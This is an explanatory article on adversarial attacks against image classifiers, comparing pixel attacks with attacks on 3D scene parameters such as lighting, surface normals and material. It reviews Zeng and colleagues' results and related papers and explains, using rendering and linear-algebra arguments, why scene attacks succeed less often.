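# Why attacks on scene parameters succeed less often than attacks on pixels, and what that means for realistic 3D threats

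## What is the difference between attacking an image and attacking the scene behind it?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network assign a label they had chosen. Most later work also changed pixels.

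A photograph, though, forms when light from a source strikes surfaces and some of it reaches a camera. An attacker could interfere with this process before the camera records the image.

Suppose a camera photographs a white mug on a desk under a lamp, and a classifier labels the picture "mug". An attacker who gets hold of the image file, or breaks into the feed between camera and classifier, could change each pixel independently. This is an image-space attack, and it needs no access to the desk. Another attacker could move the lamp, give the mug a glossier glaze, or press a shallow dent into its side, so that the camera takes a different picture. This is a physical-parameter attack, in which the attacker changes the pixels only by changing the scene.

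Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) made the first direct comparison between the two, using simulated scenes, in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019. In the mug's case, the attacker would change numbers that describe the mug and the lamp, and a function called a renderer would turn the altered description of the 3D scene into a 2D image.

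*RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use rendering, lists an object's position and the camera's properties as targets, along with lighting, texture and geometry. Of the 28 works Hull, Wang and colleagues reviewed for it, 15 altered surface texture, 7 altered geometry and only 2 altered lighting. They attribute texture's popularity to the field's origins in flat images.

### What the attacker wants and knows

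An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier returns the wrong label the attacker chose. If the object is a mug, any label except "mug" counts as success for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack might require "teapot".

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has access to neither. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual black-box setting as one where the attacker can submit any image and read the confidence scores, as the user of an image-recognition app can. It distinguishes this from a stricter "no-box" case, where the attacker cannot query the model and has to prepare the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target.

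NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies adversarial examples as "evasion attacks", in which the attacker modifies the inputs of a model already in use without changing its training. According to NIST, the attacker must be able to control those inputs. In a scene attack that control is indirect, because the attacker decides only what is in front of the camera.

The success rate is the share of the model's correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. If a classifier labels 200 pictures correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 150 of them, the success rate is 75%. This figure means little unless the size of the change is limited, since anyone can defeat a classifier by blacking out the whole picture. The usual limit is a pixel budget, the largest change that the attack may make to any pixel value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and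 Szegedy, 2014) justifies such a limit by how computers store images. With 8 bits per colour value there are 256 brightness levels, so differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range are lost, and a sensible classifier should not respond to them. Zeng and colleagues allowed larger changes, up to 18 levels out of 255, when they attacked through a renderer that supplies gradients.

### From scene to label

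The whole chain from mug to label fits in one line:

Z = f(r(X))

X is the list of scene parameters, and the renderer r turns it into an image, Y = r(X). The model f takes Y and outputs Z, which has one score per label. An image-space attack changes Y directly, without regard to X, while a physical-parameter attack changes X and can affect Y only through the renderer.

As r, Zeng and colleagues used the renderer from *Material Editing Using a Physically Based Rendering Network* (Liu, Ceylan and colleagues, 2017). The camera stays fixed, and the renderer takes three kinds of input.

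A surface normal is the direction a small piece of surface faces. On the side of the mug, the normals fan out like the spokes of a wheel, and the pieces that face the lamp are brightest. The renderer's only description of shape is one normal for each pixel, so an attacker who edits normals can shade the mug as if it had a dent without changing its outline.

Environment lighting is a panorama wrapped around the scene. Each point in the panorama records how much light arrives from that direction, so the desk lamp would be a bright patch.

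Material parameters describe how the surface scatters light, for instance whether the glaze is matt or glossy. Liu and colleagues describe a material with 108 numbers. Each of the three colour channels has three overlapping scattering patterns, each pattern has two coefficients, and six numbers describe how each coefficient varies with the angle of the light (3 × 3 × 2 × 6 = 108).

Albedo is the fraction of light of each colour that a surface point reflects, in effect its paint colour. This renderer has no separate input for albedo because the material numbers already contain the colour. Albedo still matters here because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, an image-space attack amounts to changing it pixel by pixel, as if someone had repainted the mug in hundreds of thousands of tiny dots.

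The table compares these inputs with the pixels of a 448 × 448 image, the size Zeng and colleagues rendered. The lighting row uses the resolution from Liu and colleagues' design.

| What the attacker changes | How many numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 3 per pixel | 602,112 |
| Surface normals | 2 angles per pixel | 401,408 |
| Environment lighting | 64 × 128 directions, 3 colours each | 24,576 |
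| Material | 108 per material | 108 |
| Albedo | 3 per surface point | depends on how finely the paint can vary |

To get the colour of a pixel, the renderer adds up the light from every direction in the panorama:

pixel = Σ (reflectance × light intensity × cosine)

The reflectance comes from the material and depends on the directions of the light and the camera. The cosine is taken of the angle between the surface normal and the incoming light. It is 1 where the surface faces the light directly and 0.5 where it is tilted by 60 degrees, and the renderer sets it to 0 where the surface faces away. Each term also has a fixed weight for the patch of sky its direction covers. The sum for each pixel uses only that pixel's normal, but the sums for all pixels use the same lighting panorama and material.

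Liu and colleagues use a renderer with simplified physics. It treats all light as coming from far away and leaves out light that bounces from one surface to another or travels beneath a surface. It therefore cannot produce the faint tint that a real white mug would pick up from a red notebook lying next to it.

### How a gradient travels back to the lamp

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input, that give how fast some output rises or falls as that input increases. An attacker with access to the network's weights can compute the slopes for all pixels in one backward pass, using backpropagation, the same method engineers use for training.

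Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. Let J be the model's error on the correct label and ε the pixel budget. The attacker changes every pixel value by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the error:

Y′ = Y + ε · sign(∂J/∂Y)

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that in a targeted attack, J becomes the error on the label the attacker wants, and the plus sign becomes a minus so that this error falls. Zeng and colleagues ran an iterative version with small steps, stopping as soon as the label flipped or after 120 steps.

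Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small steps add up because networks behave almost linearly. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average size m, changing every value by ε in the right direction moves the score by ε × m × n. With the 602,112 values in the table, a budget of 1/255 and an invented average weight of 0.01, the score moves by about 24, although each value contributes very little.

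A scene attack needs one more link. If the renderer is differentiable, meaning that it also supplies the slope of each pixel with respect to each scene parameter, the chain rule joins the two halves. For a single scene parameter x:

∂J/∂x = Σ (∂J/∂pixel) × (∂pixel/∂x), summed over all pixels

Suppose the mug covers three pixels, and the "mug" score changes by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.05 per unit of brightness in each. Turning up the lamp brightens the pixels by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying each pixel's two numbers gives +0.1, −0.05 and −0.005, which sum to +0.045. A brighter lamp therefore raises the "mug" score slightly, so an untargeted attacker dims the lamp.

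In Liu and colleagues' renderer, the slope of a pixel with respect to the light from one direction is the reflectance times the cosine, so it is zero wherever the surface faces away from that light. The chain of slopes is longer for shape. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) described shape as a mesh of triangles and followed the slopes from error to pixel to normal to the positions of the triangles' corners. This attack moves the surface itself, which changes the normals.

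Zeng and colleagues changed the scene parameters in steps. After each step, they rendered the image again and compared it with the original. If a pixel's value had changed by more than the limit of 18 levels, they reduced the change to that limit. The image then no longer exactly matched the scene parameters, so they kept the steps small to make these reductions rare.

### Renderers without gradients

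Many good renderers supply no slopes, partly because of how they decide what is visible. Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Differentiable Rendering* that a standard renderer finds the nearest triangle covering each pixel. As the mug turns, that choice jumps from one triangle to the next, and a jump has no useful slope. The colour calculation that follows is smooth. Zeng and colleagues concluded that a differentiable renderer could not handle rotating or moving an object, but Kato and colleagues describe ways round the problem, such as blurring the edges so several triangles contribute to each pixel.

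For these changes Zeng and colleagues switched to Blender, an open-source 3D program, and estimated the slopes by finite differences. The attacker nudges a parameter x up by a small amount δ, renders the image and notes the error, then does the same with a nudge down:

slope ≈ (J(x + δ) − J(x − δ)) / 2δ

This method takes two renderings and two runs of the model for each parameter. It doesn't need access to the internals of the renderer or the model, so it also works as a black-box attack on the model. Chen and colleagues had introduced it for pixels, and they updated only a few at a time because a full gradient takes so many runs. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, which would take 536,406 runs.

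A Blender scene is far smaller. For object classification, Zeng and colleagues let the attack change 14 numbers:

- five for the lighting (the strength of the general light, the strength of one lamp, and the lamp's position in three coordinates)
- three each for the object's colour, position and rotation

A full set of slopes takes 28 runs. In this case, the attack's objective includes a penalty that grows with the squared size of the image change, and there is no hard pixel budget.

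### Measuring the size of the change

To compare a repainted pixel with a dimmed lamp, Zeng and colleagues needed a common scale. Scene parameters do not provide one, because brightness has a fixed range while an object can move any distance at all. They measured the change in the final image instead and called the result perceptibility, p:

p = √( (1/N) · Σ ‖Δy‖² )

N is the number of pixels, and Δy is the change in one pixel's red, green and blue values on a scale from 0 to 1. ‖Δy‖² is the sum of the squares of those three changes. The formula averages this sum over all pixels and takes the square root. Szegedy and colleagues had used the same measure on greyscale digits, with one value per pixel.

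Changing all three colour values of every pixel by one brightness level gives p = √3/255, or about 0.0068. Zeng and colleagues report p in thousandths, so they would print this as 6.8. Changing every colour value by the full 18 levels would give a p of about 0.122.

The pixel budget caps the largest change, whereas p is a kind of average, so very different pictures can have the same p. Moving 1% of the pixels by 18 levels gives p ≈ 0.012, and so does moving all of them by 1.8 levels. The first change might show up as a bright speck on the mug, while people probably wouldn't notice the second. Despite its name, p does not measure what a person perceives. Chen and colleagues said it is an open question how best to measure similarity between an original and its altered copy, and Liu, Tao and colleagues proposed limiting the change in the lighting or the shape rather than in the pixels.

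## How much weaker were scene attacks in a direct comparison?

Zeng and colleagues used p as a common scale to compare pixel attacks and scene attacks on the same networks and pictures. The scene attacks succeeded less often and changed the image more. The gap in success rate ranged from about 5 to about 96 percentage points, depending on which scene parameters the attacker controlled.

The comparison tested networks on two tasks, naming the object in a picture and answering a question about a scene. Each task was run twice, once with the renderer that supplies gradients and once with Blender. All the attacks were untargeted.

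### The pictures and the networks

The objects came from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models. The version used has 55 categories, such as caps, benches and tables. For the renderer with gradients, Zeng and colleagues took 125 models from each category and rendered each from four fixed viewpoints, for a total of 500 training pictures per category. They rendered another 200 per category for testing.

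The attacks targeted two networks. AlexNet has 8 layers and dates from 2012, while ResNet-34 has 34 layers and is a few years newer. Both could already label ordinary photographs, and Zeng and colleagues trained them further on the rendered pictures. AlexNet then labelled 73.59% of the test pictures correctly, and ResNet-34 labelled 79.35%. Neither network was new when the paper appeared at CVPR in 2019, so these first results may not carry over to the vision systems of 2026.

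To compare attacks fairly, the team chose 233 pictures that both networks got right, favouring those on which ResNet-34 was most confident. They tried every attack on each picture.

For the second task, Zeng and colleagues used CLEVR, a program that generates scenes of simple solid objects and questions about them, such as how many other purple objects have the same shape as the purple matte object. They attacked IEP (Inferring and Executing Programs), a published network, without modifying it. IEP turns each question into a short program, then runs that program on the image, with a small neural network for each instruction. It picks its answer from a fixed list, so attacking it is much like attacking a classifier. They chose 100 scenes for which IEP answered every question correctly.

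### Results with a renderer that supplies gradients

The table gives the success rate and the average p, in thousandths, for each attack. "All three" means the attacker changed normals, lighting and material together.

| What the attacker changed | AlexNet success | AlexNet p | ResNet-34 success | ResNet-34 p | CLEVR success | CLEVR p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% | 5.7 | 99.57% | 5.1 | 96.33% | 2.1 |
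| Surface normals | 89.27% | 10.8 | 88.41% | 9.3 | 83.67% | 6.8 |
| Lighting | 29.61% | 25.8 | 14.16% | 29.3 | 48.67% | 9.5 |
| Material | 18.88% | 25.8 | 3.43% | 55.2 | 8.33% | 12.3 |
| All three | 94.42% | 18.1 | 94.85% | 16.4 | 90.67% | 8.8 |

On ResNet-34, these percentages correspond to 232 of the 233 pictures for pixels, 206 for normals, 33 for lighting, 8 for material and 221 for all three scene parameters together. The CLEVR percentages all match whole numbers out of 300, which would fit three questions for each of the 100 scenes.

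In every column, attacks on pixels succeeded most often, followed by attacks on normals, lighting and material. On ResNet-34, the pixel attack succeeded on 199 more of the 233 pictures than the lighting attack did, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

But attacks on lighting and material account for most of the gap. Editing the normals fooled ResNet-34 on only 26 fewer pictures than editing pixels did, and editing all three sets of parameters fooled it on 11 fewer. For AlexNet, the figures were 25 and 13.

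The near-tie required larger changes to the image. On the two classifiers, the normals attack needed nearly twice the p of the pixel attack, and the combined attack needed a little over three times as much. On CLEVR the ratios were about three and four. These changes are still small. The combined attack on ResNet-34 changed the picture about as much as shifting every colour value by 2.4 levels out of 255. The lighting attack changed it by the equivalent of 4.3 levels, and the material attack by 8.1.

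The material figure may be unreliable. Zeng and colleagues discuss p mainly for the attacks that worked, and if the average covers only those, the 55.2 for material on ResNet-34 is based on eight images. Each attack also stopped when the label flipped, so p measures how much the image had changed by then, not the smallest change that would have worked, and the attacks used different step sizes.

The combined attack fooled ResNet-34 on only 15 more pictures than the attack on normals alone, yet its p was about 1.8 times as large. The attack moves every parameter by a full step, however little that parameter helps, so adding lighting and material probably changed the images a good deal but raised the success rate only a little.

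Zeng and colleagues explain the success of the normals attack by pointing out that changing a normal has a very local effect, whereas changing the light or the material alters many pixels at once. The normals attack is also the scene attack most like a pixel attack, because it has two free numbers per pixel. Carrying it out on a real mug would require reshaping the surface at the scale of single pixels. For an attacker who can only move a lamp, the relevant figure is in the lighting row, where the success rate on ResNet-34 was 14.16%.

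Lighting attacks also had the most variable results, succeeding on 14% of the pictures with ResNet-34, 30% with AlexNet and 49% on CLEVR. The two classifiers saw the same pictures, but ResNet-34 was especially confident about them, which may have made it harder to fool. CLEVR differs in the task, the scenes and the network, so we can't tell from these results which difference made lighting more effective there.

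Some CLEVR questions ask whether an object is metal or rubber. Attacks on the material parameters did no better on these questions than on others, because the limit on image change kept the material close to the original.

Some of the wrong answers were also surprisingly absurd. After one attack, IEP answered "no" to a question about an object's shape, even though it can rule out most answers, including that one, from the wording of the question alone.

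### Results with Blender

The second experiment is closer to what a person could do to a real object. The attacker could no longer change the surface normals. For a single object, the attacker could change only 14 numbers, which set the lighting, colour, position and rotation. On CLEVR, there were 12 numbers for three lamps, plus a few for each object.

This test used new pictures, rendered with the camera at a fixed height and distance and the object seen from a random direction within half a turn. The networks were less accurate on these, with AlexNet labelling 65.89% correctly and ResNet-34 68.88%. In 51 of the 55 categories, at least two pictures were labelled correctly. The test used the two correctly labelled pictures with the highest confidence from each of those categories, 102 in total.

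| Network and test set | Steps allowed | Successes by pixels | Successes by scene parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 102 pictures | 500 | 99 | 14 |
| ResNet-34, 102 pictures | 200 | 102 | 6 |
| IEP, 100 CLEVR scenes | 500 | 66 | 22 |

In their conference talk, Zeng and colleagues rounded the scene results to about 10% for objects and about 20% for CLEVR. Their paper doesn't tabulate p for this experiment, but they concluded from plots of image change over time that scene attacks needed much larger changes here too.

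Attacks were limited to 200 steps against ResNet-34 and 500 against AlexNet, so the 6 and the 14 in the table don't show which network resists scene attacks better. On CLEVR, the pixel attack succeeded on 66 scenes after 500 steps and 93 after 1,200. The team capped the scene attack at 500 steps to save computing time, so the 22 might also have risen with more steps.

Against ResNet-34, scene attacks succeeded on 94.85% of the pictures in one experiment and on about 6% in the other. The two experiments differed in at least three ways. In the second, the attacker could no longer change the normals, had to estimate the slopes instead of computing them exactly, and faced a penalty on image change instead of a fixed cap. Each difference could have lowered the success rate, and Zeng and colleagues did not test them separately.

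The few attacks that worked made only small changes to the scene. In one, the attacker turned a cap by about half a degree, shifted it by roughly a thousandth of its distance from the camera, and slightly changed its colour and the lamp. ResNet-34 then labelled the cap a helmet, with 49.6% confidence according to Zeng and colleagues' conference poster.

Attacks that change so few numbers are also easy to analyse. Zeng and colleagues sorted the 14 numbers into four groups (lighting, rotation, position and colour) and tested all 16 combinations of the groups on several successful attacks. They found no single weakness shared by all the objects. In one case, changing colour and rotation together did about as much damage as the sum of the two separate changes. In another, rotation had almost no effect alone, but adding it to the colour change cut the network's confidence in the true label by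 26%. A third picture was especially sensitive to rotation.

On CLEVR, the attack often worked mainly by changing the colour of the object the question asked about, although the attack algorithm had no access to the question. The 22 successes may therefore not all be adversarial examples, because turning a purple object blue changes the correct count of purple objects. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that, when they inspected the pictures, the penalty on image change had kept the original answers correct.

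### Can a scene reproduce a pixel attack?

Zeng and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, searching for normals, lighting and material that would reproduce the images made by pixel attacks. A match would mean that the pixel attack corresponds to a change that could happen in the physical scene, such as a slight dent in the object or a shift in the light.

The search tried to make this quantity as small as possible:

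‖(Y + ΔY) − r(X + ΔX)‖₁

Y + ΔY is the image after the pixel attack, and r(X + ΔX) is the rendering of the altered scene. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences over all pixel values, which is zero if the two images match perfectly.

Zeng and colleagues tried three step sizes with two standard optimisation methods. For the attacks on AlexNet, the difference between the rendering and the attacked picture stayed mostly constant during the search. When AlexNet classified the re-rendered pictures, it kept the wrong label in only 8 of 233 cases and went back to the true one in the vast majority. Asked in the talk whether the scene can explain pixel attacks, Zeng and colleagues answered "No for 97% of the case", which fits this count.

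The return of the true labels is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the search starts from the original scene, and AlexNet labels the picture of that scene correctly. A search that made no progress would also return the true label every time. The failure to match the attacked picture is therefore more informative, but it has two possible explanations: either no scene parameters within reach produce that picture, or they exist and the search missed them. The paper does not rule out either, and on the poster Zeng and colleagues restrict the claim to "current optimization algorithms". The talk gives a flat "No" without that restriction.

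Albedo is another exception because changing it at every pixel would reproduce any of these pixel attacks, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. The search could not use it, and in the talk they called such a change "unrealistic to implement". The reverse test therefore applies only to normals, lighting and material as one simplified renderer handles them, and it doesn't show that pixel attacks are physically impossible. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that re-rendering might serve as a defence, since it removed most of the wrong labels.

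### How thin the evidence is

All of these numbers come from one team, which used three networks and two renderers and never photographed a real object. The team stayed in simulators because, as Zeng explained in an interview at the conference, it is very difficult to make such changes in the real world, turn them into an image and then find out whether the attack worked. The team acknowledges in the paper that real-world tests are needed.

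Other researchers have mostly attacked texture instead. Of the 24 attack papers that Hull and colleagues surveyed, only the paper by Zeng and colleagues and *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* alter lighting. Hull and colleagues call lighting "underexplored" and blame a lack of tools for realistically controlling light across a whole scene. They also count 5 works that change an object's pose and 1 that changes the camera.

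No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison on equal terms. That would mean attacking the same model on the same pictures, with the same limit on image change, once through pixels and once through lighting or material. Several recent papers come close in some respects.

The closest experiment to a direct comparison is probably the one in *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They attacked models that write captions for photographs, using a program that changes the lighting in a photograph to match a "lighting image", a simple blend from one colour to another. Their attack could change either the few numbers that define the blend or the lighting image's individual pixels. They measured the damage with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

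On 1,000 photographs, the captioning model BLIP2 scored 0.757 without an attack. Changing the few numbers lowered the score to 0.692, changing the lighting image freely lowered it to 0.612, and doing both lowered it to 0.605. The freer attack lowered the score more than twice as much as the restricted one, which agrees with the advantage that normals had over lighting in 2019. But even the freer attack could change the photograph only through the relighting program. Yang and colleagues compared their method with six earlier attacks on colour or light, but not with an ordinary pixel attack.

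Two other papers report large effects from lighting on CLIP models, which classify a photograph by matching it to written labels. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added three virtual lights to each of 300 photographs and searched for the most damaging positions, strengths and sizes. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 97% to 46%, while that of a larger model, EVA-CLIP, fell only from 98% to 84%. Lights with random settings lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to 71%, which is about half of the drop that the search produced.

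In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked the same 300 photographs with a coloured triangle of light defined by nine numbers. The attack cut OpenCLIP's accuracy to 29% and EVA-CLIP's to 36%.

OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by 51 percentage points in one study and 68 in the other, far more than the 14.16% that lighting achieved against ResNet-34. EVA-CLIP lost 62 points to the coloured triangle but only 14 to the three virtual lights. Even the large drops do not show that the gap has closed, because neither attack had to stay within the pixel limit of the 2019 experiment. Both papers compare their results only with other lighting attacks, so they do not show how an unrestricted pixel attack would have done on the same 300 photographs. The 2019 results suggest that it would have fooled nearly every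 model nearly every time.

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack on the image with an attack on the scene, testing both on models that control a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. A flat patch added to the image made the robot fail its task 100% of the time, but the failure rate dropped to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and to 63.4% when the object's orientation changed. With an adversarial texture wrapped around the object, the robot failed between 80.8% and 88.1% of the time under such changes. The image attack was therefore stronger from the original view but weaker from others. The scene attack changed only texture, which is close to the albedo change that Zeng and colleagues had set aside as unrealistic, so the comparison doesn't cover attacks on lighting or material.

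Recent papers often have the tools to attack lighting and material but use them for other purposes. *R-PGA* (2026) uses a renderer with separate inputs for albedo, metallic shine, normals and roughness, and its attack optimises the albedo. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for evaluating attacks in simulated scenes, uses weather as a test condition. Textures that fooled an object detector worked equally well in all nine kinds of weather. *UniTexture* (2026) first fits lighting and material values until the rendered object matches what a robot's cameras record, then freezes those values and attacks only the texture.

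## Why does rendering limit which image changes an attacker can reach?

Zeng and colleagues attribute the weakness of scene attacks to the way rendering makes pixels change together. How much this limits the attacker depends on the parameter, and linear algebra gives an estimate for small changes.

### A single pixel

A matt surface scatters light equally in all directions, so it looks equally bright from wherever the camera stands. Under one white lamp of strength 1, the renderer's sum shrinks to

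pixel = albedo × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the surface normal and the direction of the lamp. Take a patch of brown glaze with an albedo of 0.8 for red, 0.4 for green and 0.2 for blue. If an attacker tilts the patch from 30 to 35 degrees, the cosine drops from 0.866 to 0.819, and the three colour values change by about −0.0375, −0.0187 and −0.0094. That is 9.6, 4.8 and 2.4 brightness levels out of 255.

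All three colour values fall but stay in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, as they would at any other tilt. A pixel attacker could lower the red and raise the blue, but an attacker who changes only the normal can't do that under a white lamp. They can only scale the three values together, which is one direction of colour change out of three. Changing the normal's second angle doesn't help, because it turns the patch around the line to the lamp and leaves θ unchanged. It would help if lamps of different colours shone from different sides, but two angles still couldn't control three colour values independently.

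The effect of a tilt also depends on the patch's starting angle. Tilting a patch that directly faces the lamp can only darken it, and a tilt of five degrees dims it by just 0.4%, compared with 5.4% for a tilt from 30 to 35 degrees.

Lighting gives the attacker even less freedom. If an object is matt and casts no shadow on itself, distant light brightens any two points with the same normal and albedo equally, so their pixels change together however the attacker alters the lighting panorama. On an evenly coloured mug of this kind with straight sides, all the points on a vertical line down the side share one normal. The attacker can therefore produce only vertical bands there, and can't brighten the top of a line while darkening the bottom.

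### All the pixels at once

The slopes of every pixel with respect to every scene parameter form a large table called the Jacobian, J. It has one row for each pixel value and one column for each parameter. For small changes,

ΔY ≈ J ΔX

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the slopes as constant while the scene changes. For the tilted patch, the slope at 30 degrees gives a predicted drop of 0.0436 in the cosine, but the actual drop is 0.0469.

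Each column of J is a picture of how the image changes when one parameter increases slightly. To first order, the image changes an attacker can reach are the weighted sums of these pictures, which make up the column space of J. A scene with ten adjustable parameters therefore gives at most ten independent directions of change, even if the image has 602,112 values.

Changing one surface normal affects only a single pixel, while changing a lighting parameter affects every part of the object that the light reaches.

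### The price of a restricted choice

To see what the restriction costs, suppose the classifier is linear. The right label's lead over some wrong label is then a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Call the list of weights w and the current lead g, the margin. If the attacker changes the image by r, the lead changes by w · r, which means multiplying each weight by the change in its pixel value and adding everything up. Let ‖r‖ be the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a given length, the lead falls fastest when r points exactly against w, and it then falls by ‖w‖ × ‖r‖. So the smallest change that wipes out the lead is

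g / ‖w‖ for an attack on the pixels.

A scene attacker has to pick r from the column space. Let P be the projection onto that space, the operation that replaces any picture with the closest reachable one. The part of w that P removes is at right angles to every reachable r, so it contributes nothing to w · r. Only Pw counts, and the smallest successful change becomes

g / ‖Pw‖ for an attack on the scene.

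Since Pw is never longer than w, the scene attacker needs a change at least as large as the pixel attacker's. If Pw is zero, no small change to the scene lowers the lead.

In the three-pixel mug example from earlier, the slopes were 0.2, −0.1 and −0.05, so ‖w‖ is 0.229. With a lead of 0.01, a pixel attacker needs a change of length 0.01 / 0.229 ≈ 0.044. The lamp changed the three pixels in the proportions 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Projecting w onto that direction leaves a length of 0.063, so an attacker who can only dim the lamp needs a change of about 0.159, or 3.6 times as much. The lamp changes the first two pixels equally, but their slopes have opposite signs, so the second pixel cancels half of the first pixel's effect.

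Perceptibility p is this same length divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so p should also be ‖w‖ / ‖Pw‖ times as large for a scene attack as for a pixel attack.

### If the reachable directions were random

For a real network and renderer, the share of w that remains after the projection would have to be measured. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) answered the question for random directions in *Robustness of classifiers*. They compared the smallest change that altered the label within a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional image space with the smallest such change anywhere in that space. An attacker restricted to the subspace needs a change about √(d/m) times as large.

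No coordinate is special in a random direction, so its squared length is spread roughly evenly over all d coordinates, and any m of them hold about m/d of the total. A random m-dimensional subspace therefore keeps about m/d of the squared length of w. Taking the square root gives ‖Pw‖ ≈ √(m/d) × ‖w‖. The required change is larger because it is calculated by dividing by ‖Pw‖, which is smaller than ‖w‖.

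The theorem itself states a range. For a linear classifier with L labels, the ratio of the two smallest changes lies between √ζ₁ × √(d/m) and √ζ₂ × √(d/m), with a probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)δ, where

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m)

ζ₂ = 1 / max( δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))) )

The user chooses δ, and a smaller δ gives more certainty but a wider range. Neither ζ depends on d, and both approach 1 as m grows.

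Because of the square root, an attacker who gives up 99% of the dimensions needs a change only about 10 times as large. Fawzi and colleagues point out that this may still be too small to see in a complex picture.

Neural networks are nonlinear, and the images on which two labels tie form a curved surface. Fawzi and colleagues measured its curvature by the largest ball that touches the surface from one side without crossing it. The theorem still holds, with somewhat wider constants, if the ball's radius is at least 5ζ₂ × d/m times the distance from the image to the surface. The surface must therefore be flatter when the attacker has fewer dimensions to work in.

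They tested the prediction on four classifiers, two small ones for digits and thumbnails and two larger ones for photographs, using 1,000 images for each. With m as low as a hundredth of d, the measured change averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. For VGG-19, the largest of the four, the change when m was a hundredth of d was 1.04 times the prediction, or 10.4 times the unrestricted change.

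Fawzi and colleagues also tried a subspace that was not truly random. They built it from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes, with d/m about 228. Adding a faint mixture of these words to a photograph made the network label it "pineapple", although the picture looked unchanged. The formula would predict a factor of 15 here, but they give no measured factor. This result comes from a single image, but it suggests that structured patterns can work too.

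### From 64 to 5

Liu, Tao and colleagues described lighting with 49 numbers for each colour, 147 in total. A 448 × 448 colour image has 602,112 values, so d/m is 602,112 / 147 = 4,096, and its square root is 64. If the 147 directions in which lighting can change the image were random, a lighting attack would need about 64 times the change that a pixel attack needs. With the theorem's constants and 55 labels, this factor would lie between about 50 and 89 with a probability of nearly 99%.

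This is an extrapolation even for random directions, because the experiments stopped at a d/m of 100. Here the ball would need a radius more than 20,000 times the distance to the tie surface. Fawzi and colleagues estimated from two-dimensional slices that their networks were flat enough for a d/m of about 1,000.

Zeng and colleagues measured a far smaller penalty. In their experiment, p was 4.5 to 5.7 times as large for lighting as for pixels.

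Part of the difference may come from which attacks p covers. If it covers only the successful ones, it leaves out the pictures that needed the largest changes. The pixel limit also caps p at 0.122, which is only 24 times the average p of the pixel attack on ResNet-34, so no lighting attack on that network could have recorded a ratio of 64. A picture that needed such a change would have counted as a failure, so the restriction from rendering would lower the success rate rather than raise p. In addition, p does not measure the smallest successful change, which is what the theorem describes.

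The directions aren't random either, because the columns of a lighting Jacobian are smooth shading patterns, and many of them appear in a network's training pictures of lit objects. Training could make the network sensitive to shading, because shading reveals shape, and this would push the factor below the random estimate. It could also make the network ignore shading, because the label stays the same when the light changes, and this would push the factor above the estimate. The theorem doesn't determine which effect is larger.

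The two teams used different lighting models. The panorama that Liu, Ceylan and colleagues designed has 24,576 numbers, and √(602,112 / 24,576) is 4.95. The close match between this figure and the measured ratios may well be luck, because the calculation assumes that each of the 24,576 numbers changes the image independently, and on a matt surface most of them do not.

### Why matt objects hide the details of the light

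If an attacker splits one bright lamp into two half-strength lamps a little way apart, the brightness the renderer computes for a point on a matt surface hardly changes. That brightness depends on a blurred version of the lighting panorama, in which fine patterns average out.

Spherical harmonics are a fixed family of patterns on a sphere, ordered from coarse to fine. Any panorama is a weighted sum of these patterns, just as any sound is a sum of pure tones. They are grouped into bands numbered from 0, and band l contains 2l + 1 patterns. *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022), a study of lighting in computer-generated pictures, describes band 0 as the ambient light and the three patterns of band 1 as light from above or below, front or back, and left or right. Band 2 adds finer directional effects.

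*Photometric Stereo by Hemispherical Metric Embedding* (2017) describes matt reflection as a convolution, the mathematical operation behind blurring. A convolution multiplies each band by its own factor. Liu, Tao and colleagues take the formula for these factors from a 2003 paper by Basri and Jacobs. The table shows the size of each factor relative to band 0, for the seven bands that make up the 49 numbers per colour.

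| Band | Patterns per colour | Strength in the image of a matt surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 1/24 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | 1/64 |

Bands 3 and 5 of the lighting don't affect the picture of a matt object, however much of them an attacker adds. They account for 18 of the 49 numbers per colour, so only 93 of the 147 numbers across the three colours can have any effect.

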